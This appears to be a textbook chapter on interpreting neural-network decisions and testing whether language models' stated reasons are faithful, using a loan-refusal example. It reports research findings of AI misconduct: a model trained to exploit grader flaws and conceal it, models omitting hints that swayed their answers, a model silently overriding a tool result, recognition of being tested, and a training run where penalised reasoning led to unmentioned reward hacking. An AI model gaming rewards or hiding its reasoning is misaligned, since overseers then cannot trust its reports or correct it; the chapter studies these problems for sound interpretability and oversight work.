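Most of the methods described so far need only the network's inputs and outputs. A lender that runs its own network can also record the neurons' activations for each application. If some pattern in the activations stands for "short employment", and changing that pattern changes the score, the lender has evidence of how the network got from the facts to the refusal. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

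### Probes and concept directions

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations of one layer. If h is the list of activations, a typical probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, and σ turns the sum into a probability. To find out whether the lender's network represents postcodes, an engineer could run 10,000 old applications through it, save the activations and train a probe to pick out the applicants from one postcode. If the probe does well on new applications, the activations contain the postcode.

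A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Suppose the last layer before the score has two neurons, one that responds to debt and one that responds to the postcode, and the weight on the second is zero. A probe can recover the postcode perfectly even though it has no effect on the score. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in models' activations. They caution that researchers still need to think carefully about what the presence of this information implies.

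Researchers test whether the information affects the output by changing it. They average the activations for inputs that involve a concept, then subtract the average for similar inputs that do not. They call the result, v, a concept direction. While the network runs, they replace its activations h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. If the concept is the postcode and no reasonable α changes the loan score, the network is probably not using the postcode in that form at that layer.

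Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a direction of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model. They compared the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested with those on a matched prompt. In three safety tests where the model showed signs of recognising a test, weakening the direction steadily reduced those signs, including remarks in the model's own text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that such experiments do not settle what the internal state represents. The results would look the same if it represented artificial wording or the formatting of a benchmark.

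### Sparse features

A probe can find only a concept that somebody thought to look for. Reading the neurons one by one doesn't help much either, because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions d₁ to dₘ, called features, such that

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

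with nearly all of the a's equal to zero for any one input. Its training penalises both the error in this approximation and the number or size of the active a's. Afterwards a person, or another language model, reads the inputs on which each feature is most active and gives it a name.

The name an engineer gives a feature is a guess. Šekrst and Geld point out that the training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it would be just as successful if nobody could interpret the features. In the lender's network, a feature named "short employment" might respond to youth instead, since most people in new jobs are young. The engineer could check whether the feature activates for older applicants who have just changed jobs, and could suppress it to see whether the refusal depends on it. Barez and colleagues also note that some features never activate, some are duplicates, and the set of features can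 change with the random starting point.

Some reasons may not appear among the features. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors sparse features from this model. The auditors found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the grader, which was why the model added chocolate. Sparse features did not reliably help them identify the cause of the model's behaviour.

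### Tracing an answer from Dallas to Austin

A list of active features does not show how they influenced one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these influences in Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a replacement model. It imitates the original but uses 30 million sparse features in place of the neurons, which makes it easier to interpret. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, in which points represent features and lines show how strongly one feature contributed to another.

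One prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers removed minor features from the graph, named the rest using examples of text that activated them, and grouped those with similar meanings. On the main path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group that made the model likely to name a capital. The "Texas" features and this group together activated the "say Austin" features. The model also used a more direct path to the answer.

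All of this described the replacement model, so it was only a hypothesis about the original. After settling on names for the groups, the team changed each group's activity in the original model.

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" becomes less active, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" becomes less active, while "Texas" hardly changes |
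| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" features, found with a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is hard to explain unless the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced Sacramento.

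Even this trace is incomplete, because it doesn't explain attention, the mechanism a language model uses to move information between words. The method just copies the original model's attention patterns. Where the imitation differs from the original, the graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. They also warn that when they change a feature, some of the effects on other features match the graph automatically because of how they make the change, so they put most weight on the effect on the model's answer.

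In another trace from this project, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to recommend which symptom to ask a patient about next. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and for a rival diagnosis, biliary disease. The preeclampsia features activated features for symptoms that would confirm preeclampsia, and the model recommended asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead recommended asking about decreased appetite, a sign of biliary disease. A doctor reviewing the recommendation could learn from this trace which diagnosis the question was meant to test, and could disagree with that diagnosis.

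### Networks that pass through named concepts

Developers can avoid much of this searching by giving a network named concepts from the start. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised this design in 2020 as the concept bottleneck model. The first part of the network predicts concepts that people have chosen, and the second part makes the decision from those predictions alone. One of their networks graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first predicting signs that radiologists already record, such as bone spurs. To train such a network, developers need examples with a label for every concept as well as for the outcome.

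In the loan case, the first part could read payslips and bank statements and estimate the probability of high debt, c₁, and of short employment, c₂. The second part could then apply the loan formula from the discussion of gradients, 0.70 − 0.15c₁ − 0.10c₂ − 0.25c₁c₂. Suppose both concepts are at 1, but an officer sees six years of payslips. The officer can set c₂ to 0, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.55. The second part has no other inputs, so no further experiment is needed to show that the concept matters. Koh and colleagues found that corrections like this could make the final predictions more accurate.

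The decision can still depend on facts that nobody named. Suppose two applicants both have short employment and little debt, but live in different postcodes. If postcodes help to predict repayment, the first part of the network may learn to give the first applicant a c₁ of 0.20 and the second 0.30. The officer would read either number as "probably not in heavy debt". But the first applicant's score is 0.52 and the second's is 0.48, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second because of their postcodes. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues examined this problem, called leakage, in 2021.

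If the first part can pass on only a yes or a no, both applicants get 0.60 and the leak stops. The network then loses any useful information that the list of concepts leaves out, so it may become less accurate. Developers can recover the accuracy by adding an unnamed channel beside the concepts, but then an officer who corrects every concept may still leave the real reason uncorrected.

### Neurons as reasons for and against an output

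*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) proposes a way to interpret a network's existing neurons without training a second model. It starts from what philosophers call epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something, as black clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain. One reason can support several conclusions with different strengths, and reasons can add up or cancel out. The paper treats a neuron's activations as a reason in this sense.

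To calculate its strength, they choose a set of cases and give each case w a starting probability b(w), normally the same for all. The neuron's activation in that case is r(w). The neuron then changes the probabilities to

b′(w) = b(w)e^r(w) / Σᵥ b(v)e^r(v)

so that cases in which it is more active become more probable. A proposition A is the set of cases where it is true, and the neuron's reason strength for A is

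D = ½ log [ (b′(A) / b′(not A)) ÷ (b(A) / b(not A)) ]

This is half the logarithm of the factor by which the neuron multiplies the odds of A. It is positive if the neuron's activity is evidence for A and negative if it is evidence against A. For a group of neurons, the activations are added up first.

Suppose the four kinds of applicant in the loan example are equally probable, and a neuron has an activation of 2 when both adverse facts are present and 0 otherwise. The neuron raises the odds of "both facts are present" from 1:3 to about 7.4:3, which gives a strength of 1. Its strength is 0.72 for "high debt", 0.72 for "short employment", and −0.57 for "neither". Because a single neuron has a strength for each concept, this measure suits neurons that take part in several concepts.

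But the formula uses only the activations. If every weight leading out of this neuron were zero, its strengths would be the same, even though it could not affect the score. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore tested their interpretations by changing activations. They trained LeNet, a small image network, to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. For images of each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and changed each activation a to m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average. The network then always chose a different digit, except for some images of a 1. Making it choose one particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

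They also tried a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. Changing the ten neurons with the strongest reasons for and against "positive" reversed 97.9% of its correct positive answers, and a similar change reversed 98.6% of the correct negative ones. These neurons clearly affected the answer, but they were in the last layer, just before the model produces a word, so the test reveals little about how the model assessed the review.

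Developers can also train a network to have stronger reasons for correct answers. On digits with deliberately misleading noise, such a network got 44.6% right at one noise level, compared with 27.1% for an ordinary network. The results on fairness are weaker. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained networks to predict from Alabama census data whether people earned more than a threshold, and rewarded equal reason strengths for the two sexes. At a threshold of $25,000, only the fairness measure they had trained for improved. At $50,000, that measure was already perfect, and one standard measure improved.

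A neuron that responds to the postcode could also have a high reason strength for "this applicant will not repay", but that would not make the postcode an acceptable reason to refuse.

### Models that describe another model's activations

Reporting features and their strengths gives a reviewer long lists of names and numbers. Explainer models are language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary sentences.

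In *LatentQA* (2026, first posted in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained an explainer on 16,732 examples with known answers. In a typical example, a model is told to behave like a pirate and then asked about the colour of the sky. The explainer starts as a copy of that model and often receives only the activations from the question. It learns to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". To test it, Pan and colleagues told a model to play a famous person and gave the explainer the activations from the user's words. The explainer identified the person more often than GPT-4, which could read the whole conversation. When every candidate was a scientist, the difference was 18.7 percentage points.

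Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training to about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions and predicting nearby text. To rule out the possibility that an explainer merely recovers the input text from the activations and answers from that, they trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the explainer activations from a prompt containing only a name. For the openly available models, the explainer got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% without training. The models themselves could give over 80% when asked directly. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the explainer reached 35%. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong and answers even when its confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists recovery of the input text as one reason these explainers are hard to evaluate.

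Both teams needed training questions with known answers, and nobody has those for most of what happens in a large model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for them with a pair of models. One turns an activation h into a description z, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

and so rewards descriptions that contain enough information to recover h. Nothing in this formula makes the text readable. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude had written, and penalised later departures from that style. On three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

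These descriptions have helped to find real causes of model behavior. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian speaker long before the answer began. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In the audit of the model that exploited its grader, automated auditors with these descriptions could identify the cause without access to the training data.

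The descriptions also include invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the explainer named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims against the text and found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring words. These checks don't cover claims about the model's own processing, because there is no text to compare them with.

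The researchers sometimes tested a description by editing it and observing the effect. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explainer's description suggested that Opus 4.6 was going to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So the description had captured something that influences the rhyme, though the edit often failed or produced odd lines.

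Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding an activation from a description tests only whether the description identifies that activation. Suppose a description mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that there may be no other means of confirming descriptions of a model's hidden aims, which is where people most want this tool. A lender does have another way to check whether an applicant's postcode affected a decision, since it can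 resubmit the application with a different one.

Reviewers most need to know whether a fact changed the decision, and the newest results on this are discouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model got that one wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, then tested whether a description of the activations revealed the mark's influence. The descriptions stopped improving on this test after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes they made to the method clearly helped. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done with a different input. A short final round of training that penalised false claims made the descriptions considerably more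 accurate about the text, but applying the penalty throughout training made them vague.

The computation required also limits how much of a large model's activity people can read this way. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### From an internal cause to a justification

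In one audit of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a calculator tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explainer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did.

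That is a good explanation of the output, supported by two methods. Whether the output was justified depends on the standard. The answer 491 is arithmetically correct, but the model's instructions also required it to report results accurately, and the user would naturally assume that the tool had returned 491. No measurement of the activations can determine which standard should apply.

The same step is missing in the loan case. Suppose a trace leads from a feature named "short employment" to the refusal, and suppressing the feature raises the score above the approval threshold. The officer still needs payslips to confirm that the job is new, repayment records to establish that new jobs matter for people like this applicant, and a comparison with older job-changers to check that the feature is not a proxy for age. The lender must also be allowed to use the fact that the job is new. Internal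 evidence can be more useful for refuting a justification than for establishing one. If suppressing a postcode feature, with nothing else changed, reverses the refusal, the officer has good grounds to reject an explanation that mentions only debt and employment.

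## Asking a language model for its reasons and testing the answer

A lender that uses another company's language model can usually access only the text the model returns, not its activations. If such a model reads the refused borrower's file and recommends refusal, the loan officer may see up to four kinds of text, which differ in what they can reveal about what caused the recommendation.

| Text | In the loan case | What it can reveal about the cause | What it cannot reveal |
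|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Long working, with false starts, that the model wrote before its recommendation | Facts and arguments that may have shaped the recommendation, including some that the final answer omits | Anything the model computed without writing it down |
| Summary of the chain of thought | "Reviewed debts and employment history" | The topics that the working covered | Mistakes and influences that the summary leaves out |
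| Explanation written after the answer | "I recommend refusal because of high debt and short employment" | The general pattern of the model's decisions, if tests confirm it | The steps that led to this recommendation |
| Cited evidence | A link to a payslip | Little, though it lets the officer check the stated facts | Whether the model relied on the document |

A language model uses everything it has written so far to predict the next word, so its chain of thought can influence the recommendation that follows, but an explanation it writes afterwards cannot. The later explanation may still be accurate, and researchers disagree about whether a model has any special insight into how it reached its recommendation.

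Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026) acknowledge in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers have reasons to withhold the raw text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But a summary can also hide ordinary mistakes. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that summaries had replaced the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini models. One recalled that the raw text had often shown the model misunderstanding a request, or failing to process a document and then answering as if it had. This is only an anecdote, but a loan officer could easily have the same problem, because a summary such as "checked employment history" would not show that the model had failed to open the payslips.

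Cited evidence is the most useful of the four for checking facts. If the model cites a payslip from a job that began two months ago, the officer can open the payslip. But the model may have reached a refusal first and then cited only documents that support it, leaving out six years of earlier payslips. To find out whether a document affected the decision, the lender has to remove it from the file and run the model again.

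### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a known cause to the question. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with cues such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models followed the cues but did not mention them in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

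Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure for each model, question and hint was as follows:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the three wrong options at random, add a hint that points to it, and ask again.
3. Count the hint as an influence if the answer changed to the hinted option.
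4. In those cases, have a judge decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Hints added as text changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

Young ran a second judge on the same cases. It searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, then sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This judge put the overall rate at 82.6% and ranked the hints quite differently.

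| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

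According to the phrase search, models acknowledge the professor hint more often than any other, but according to Claude it ranks second from last. The phrase search counted any reasoning that mentioned the hint, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model wrote that a professor favours option B and then gave an unrelated argument for B, the phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Claude might not.

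Such differences also make studies hard to compare. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure. The likely reasons include more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement, and possible changes to the model.

The hint about an earlier answer resembles information in real loan files, such as a note that the bank refused the same person last year. By Claude's count, the models disclosed this kind of influence only about a third of the time.

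An officer who sees only the final answer will miss more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted option and searched the raw reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Raw reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
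| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with hint words only in the raw reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. These figures are rough because the search missed paraphrases, and some of its keywords, such as "source" and "consistent", could appear without any reference to the hint. Raw reasoning is also much longer, which makes accidental matches more likely. Still, accidental matches alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the gap is a good reason to ask for the raw text.

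A hint test covers only the cause that somebody planted. A model that always mentions the professor could still fail to mention that an applicant's postcode influenced its decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that newer models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

### Deleting and replacing steps

A model's reasoning may mention all the right facts and still have no effect on its answer. To check for this, researchers alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. The effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

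Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a version of the test to 16 models on up to six tasks. They had each model write its reasoning in steps, then took two main measurements:

- Necessity, N, is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
- Sufficiency, S, is the share of steps that are enough to produce the original answer when the model sees only that step.

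They combine these into a score, N × (1 − S), which is high when the answer depends on many steps together. In the loan case, the reasoning might have one sentence about debt, one about employment, and one about how often people with both problems default. If the model still recommends refusal after the lender deletes the employment sentence, that sentence was not necessary.

For most general-purpose models, few reasoning steps were necessary. Deleting any one step of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on 486 medical questions changed the answer less than 2% of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, the figure was 0.1%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, however, it was 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy in mathematics rose from 2% to 96% when it wrote out its reasoning, but only about 1% of the individual steps were necessary. Basu and Chakraborty call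 this scaffolding, because writing out the reasoning helps the model although the particular steps hardly matter.

Some of these numbers look wrong because they are far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two possible labels. Given a single step, o4-mini reproduced its original label only 1.6% of the time, and Kimi labelled only 3% of reviews correctly without written reasoning. Many of these responses probably contained no usable label. Basu and Chakraborty tried three answer formats with Kimi and concluded that the format did not cause the low score, but they do not explain how a model could do so much worse than chance. If the deletion test counted unusable responses as changed answers, it also overstated o4-mini's necessity score.

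A model can also score low even if it used the reasons it gave. Suppose the applicant has a recent bankruptcy as well as high debt and short employment, and any two of these are enough for refusal. Deleting the sentence about one of them would not change the decision, even if the model had considered all three. The model can also work out a deleted step again from the file. Basu and Chakraborty found that necessity rose to between 28% and 35% for three low-scoring models on reviews written with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. A lender would therefore learn most from files in which some facts favour approval and others favour refusal.

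Replacing a step can be more informative than deleting it. The lender could change "two months in the job" to "six years" in the model's reasoning without changing the file. If the model still recommends refusal, its answer probably did not depend on that sentence. If it switches to approval, the reasoning does affect the answer, but the drawback is that the model has followed a false sentence over the file. In Basu and Chakraborty's results, the models whose answers depended most on their written steps were also the most easily swayed by a user's opinion.

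### Predicting the answers to changed questions

A true account of how a model decides should help people predict its other decisions. If the model explains that it refused the applicant because of high debt and short employment together, a reader should expect it to approve someone with the same debt and a longer job history. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this into a test. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar question that differs in one or two facts and predicts what the first model will answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The benefit of the explanation is

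gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. The changed questions came from real datasets, so they did not describe impossible patients or employees. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%, equivalent to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The gain averaged 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

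Some explanations were much worse than the averages suggest. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. The researchers then swapped the sexes. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that the model would let the car continue again, but it steered into the men, sparing the women both times.

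This test is closer to what an officer needs than the others, since an officer who can predict the model's decisions may notice when it applies a bad rule. But the predictors were models, and people may not use the explanations as well. The test also does not measure whether the decisions are sound, so a model that refused everyone from one postcode and gave that rule as its reason would get a perfect score.

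### One model, several verdicts

Whether OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B appears to give its real reasons depends on the test. According to the Claude judge, its raw reasoning acknowledged 84.9% of the hints that had changed its answers. But none of its 819 visible answers in Young's second study contained a hint word, and when Basu and Chakraborty deleted steps from its reasoning about reviews, the label changed only 0.3% of the time.

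These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The hint test detects omitted causes, the deletion test measures whether the text affects the answer, and the prediction test measures whether the text describes a pattern in the model's behaviour. An explanation can describe that pattern correctly even if the model would have given the same answer without writing anything. Such an explanation may be enough for a decision subject who wants to know which facts counted, but it is less useful to someone who reads the reasoning to catch the model's mistakes, because a mistake may have happened outside the written text.

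Measurements inside the network also depend on the choice of test. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal concepts that were active when five models answered directly with those active when they answered after a chain of thought. The overlap was generally high. The researchers then suppressed the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Cases with above-average overlap were only about 8% more likely than cases overall to show an above-average drop. Some concepts that drove the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

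Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found only a weak or inconsistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers on mathematical and other multi-step problems. They measured how much each step and answer depended on earlier text other than the steps that logically supported it. This hidden dependence was greater when the model was uncertain. The weak link with wrong answers suggests that an officer could not rely on a faithfulness score to decide which recommendations to check.

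### Whether models know themselves better than others do

If a model has some access to its own workings, its explanations of its own answers should be better than an outsider's. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that belonged to a different family but had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
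|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the outsider was the stronger model. The paper presents this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning knowledge that others cannot get from the model's inputs and outputs. Part of the advantage could come from drawing on the chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which do not reason at length before answering, also had an advantage.

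The advantage is small, though, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The outsiders achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing how a competent model is likely to treat such a case, which an outsider can know too. This fits the example of the Claude model that misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, since it gave the same account any outsider would have given.

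Training may make models better at explaining themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to answer three kinds of question about the original: what kind of input activates an internal feature, what would happen if someone changed an activation, and how the answer would change if part of the input were removed. The researchers determined the correct answers by experiment. On the first kind of question, a trained copy scored well above an untrained one for features not seen in training.

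| Model that describes Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, without training | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor, trained | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version adapted for conversation, trained | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, trained | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative, trained | 63.9 to 74.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model is generally better placed than others to explain itself, but the table supports a weaker claim. Two closely related models did just as well as the model itself, so the advantage may come from similar internal activity. The larger model's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers used a better translation of the smaller model's activations, so poor translation, rather than a lack of self-knowledge, may explain some of the other models' disadvantage.

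Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Introspective Coupling* that explanations can depend on a model's own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint or other cue in the question. The target explanations were based on the model's behaviour before training. Training changed that behaviour somewhat, so the targets were partly out of date by the end, and a model that had merely memorised them would describe its earlier behaviour.

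Where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. When the researchers changed activations inside the model, its behaviour and its explanation also tended to shift together. If this holds for larger models, a developer could train a model once to explain itself, without collecting new explanations after every later change.

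The result depended on a second part of the training, which penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues also produced the effect with explanations from a different model that behaved similarly. They do not claim that the model is aware of its own thinking, and their questions concerned a single cue that they had already identified.

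For now, people would be unwise to trust an explanation more because the model itself gave it. Rerunning the model on the same file with one fact changed is still the safer check.

### How training can spoil the record

Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. A model may earn the reward without doing the work, for example by writing code that passes a test and does nothing else. The chain of thought often reveals this, and developers may be tempted to penalise the model for what it writes there.

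*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. The 61% refers to how often words about hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only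 the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, such wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

Rewarding only correct answers may also make a model's stated reasons less faithful, though the evidence is mixed. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Han and colleagues in which such training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without affecting accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit planted hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In Basu and Chakraborty's own deletion tests, however, the highest-scoring models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The models compared came from different companies and differed in many other ways,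 so their scores cannot be used to isolate the effect of the rewards.

The newest models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than its predecessors. It is also better at controlling what it writes there, although this does not show that it hides anything. Google describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models but still legible. A lender therefore cannot assume that test results for last year's model apply to its replacement.

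Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from several faithfulness tests, including one that rewords the reasoning to check for hidden codes, and to give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning. Some developers have already shared theirs under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Published test results would help a lender choose a model, but the lender would still have to test it on loan applications because faithfulness varies so much between tasks.

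### Testing one decision task

Suppose the lender wants to show its officers the model's explanations. It could first test them as follows:

1. **Fix what is under test.** Record the version of the model, its instructions and its settings. Save every text it returns, and get the raw chain of thought if the supplier allows it.
2. **Measure ordinary variation.** Take 500 past applications, with plenty of borderline ones, and run each several times unchanged. Some recommendations will change by chance.
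3. **Plant realistic influences.** Add a note that a senior colleague favours refusal, add an earlier refusal, or change only the postcode. If 4% of recommendations switch to refusal by chance and 16% do so with the note, about a quarter of the switches would probably have happened anyway.
4. **Look for the influence in each text separately.** Have two people read at least 100 of the changed cases and agree on what counts as an acknowledgement before any automatic judge does the rest. Report mentions and admitted reliance as separate figures.
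5. **Alter the reasoning.** If the raw text is available, delete or reverse one step at a time in files with conflicting facts. Count unusable responses separately from changed recommendations.
6. **Test prediction.** Change one or two facts to values that occur in real applications. Ask officers to predict the new recommendation without an explanation, with the model's own, and with one from another model. Calculate the gain, and list the explanations that misled most of the officers.
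7. **Test the citations.** Check that each cited document supports the stated fact, then remove the document and run the file again.
8. **Repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.** Keep the results away from any training that rewards or penalises the written reasoning.

A test that finds no omissions is weak evidence unless it covers enough cases. If a planted note changes 60 recommendations and the model's explanation mentions it every time, the true omission rate could still be about 5%.

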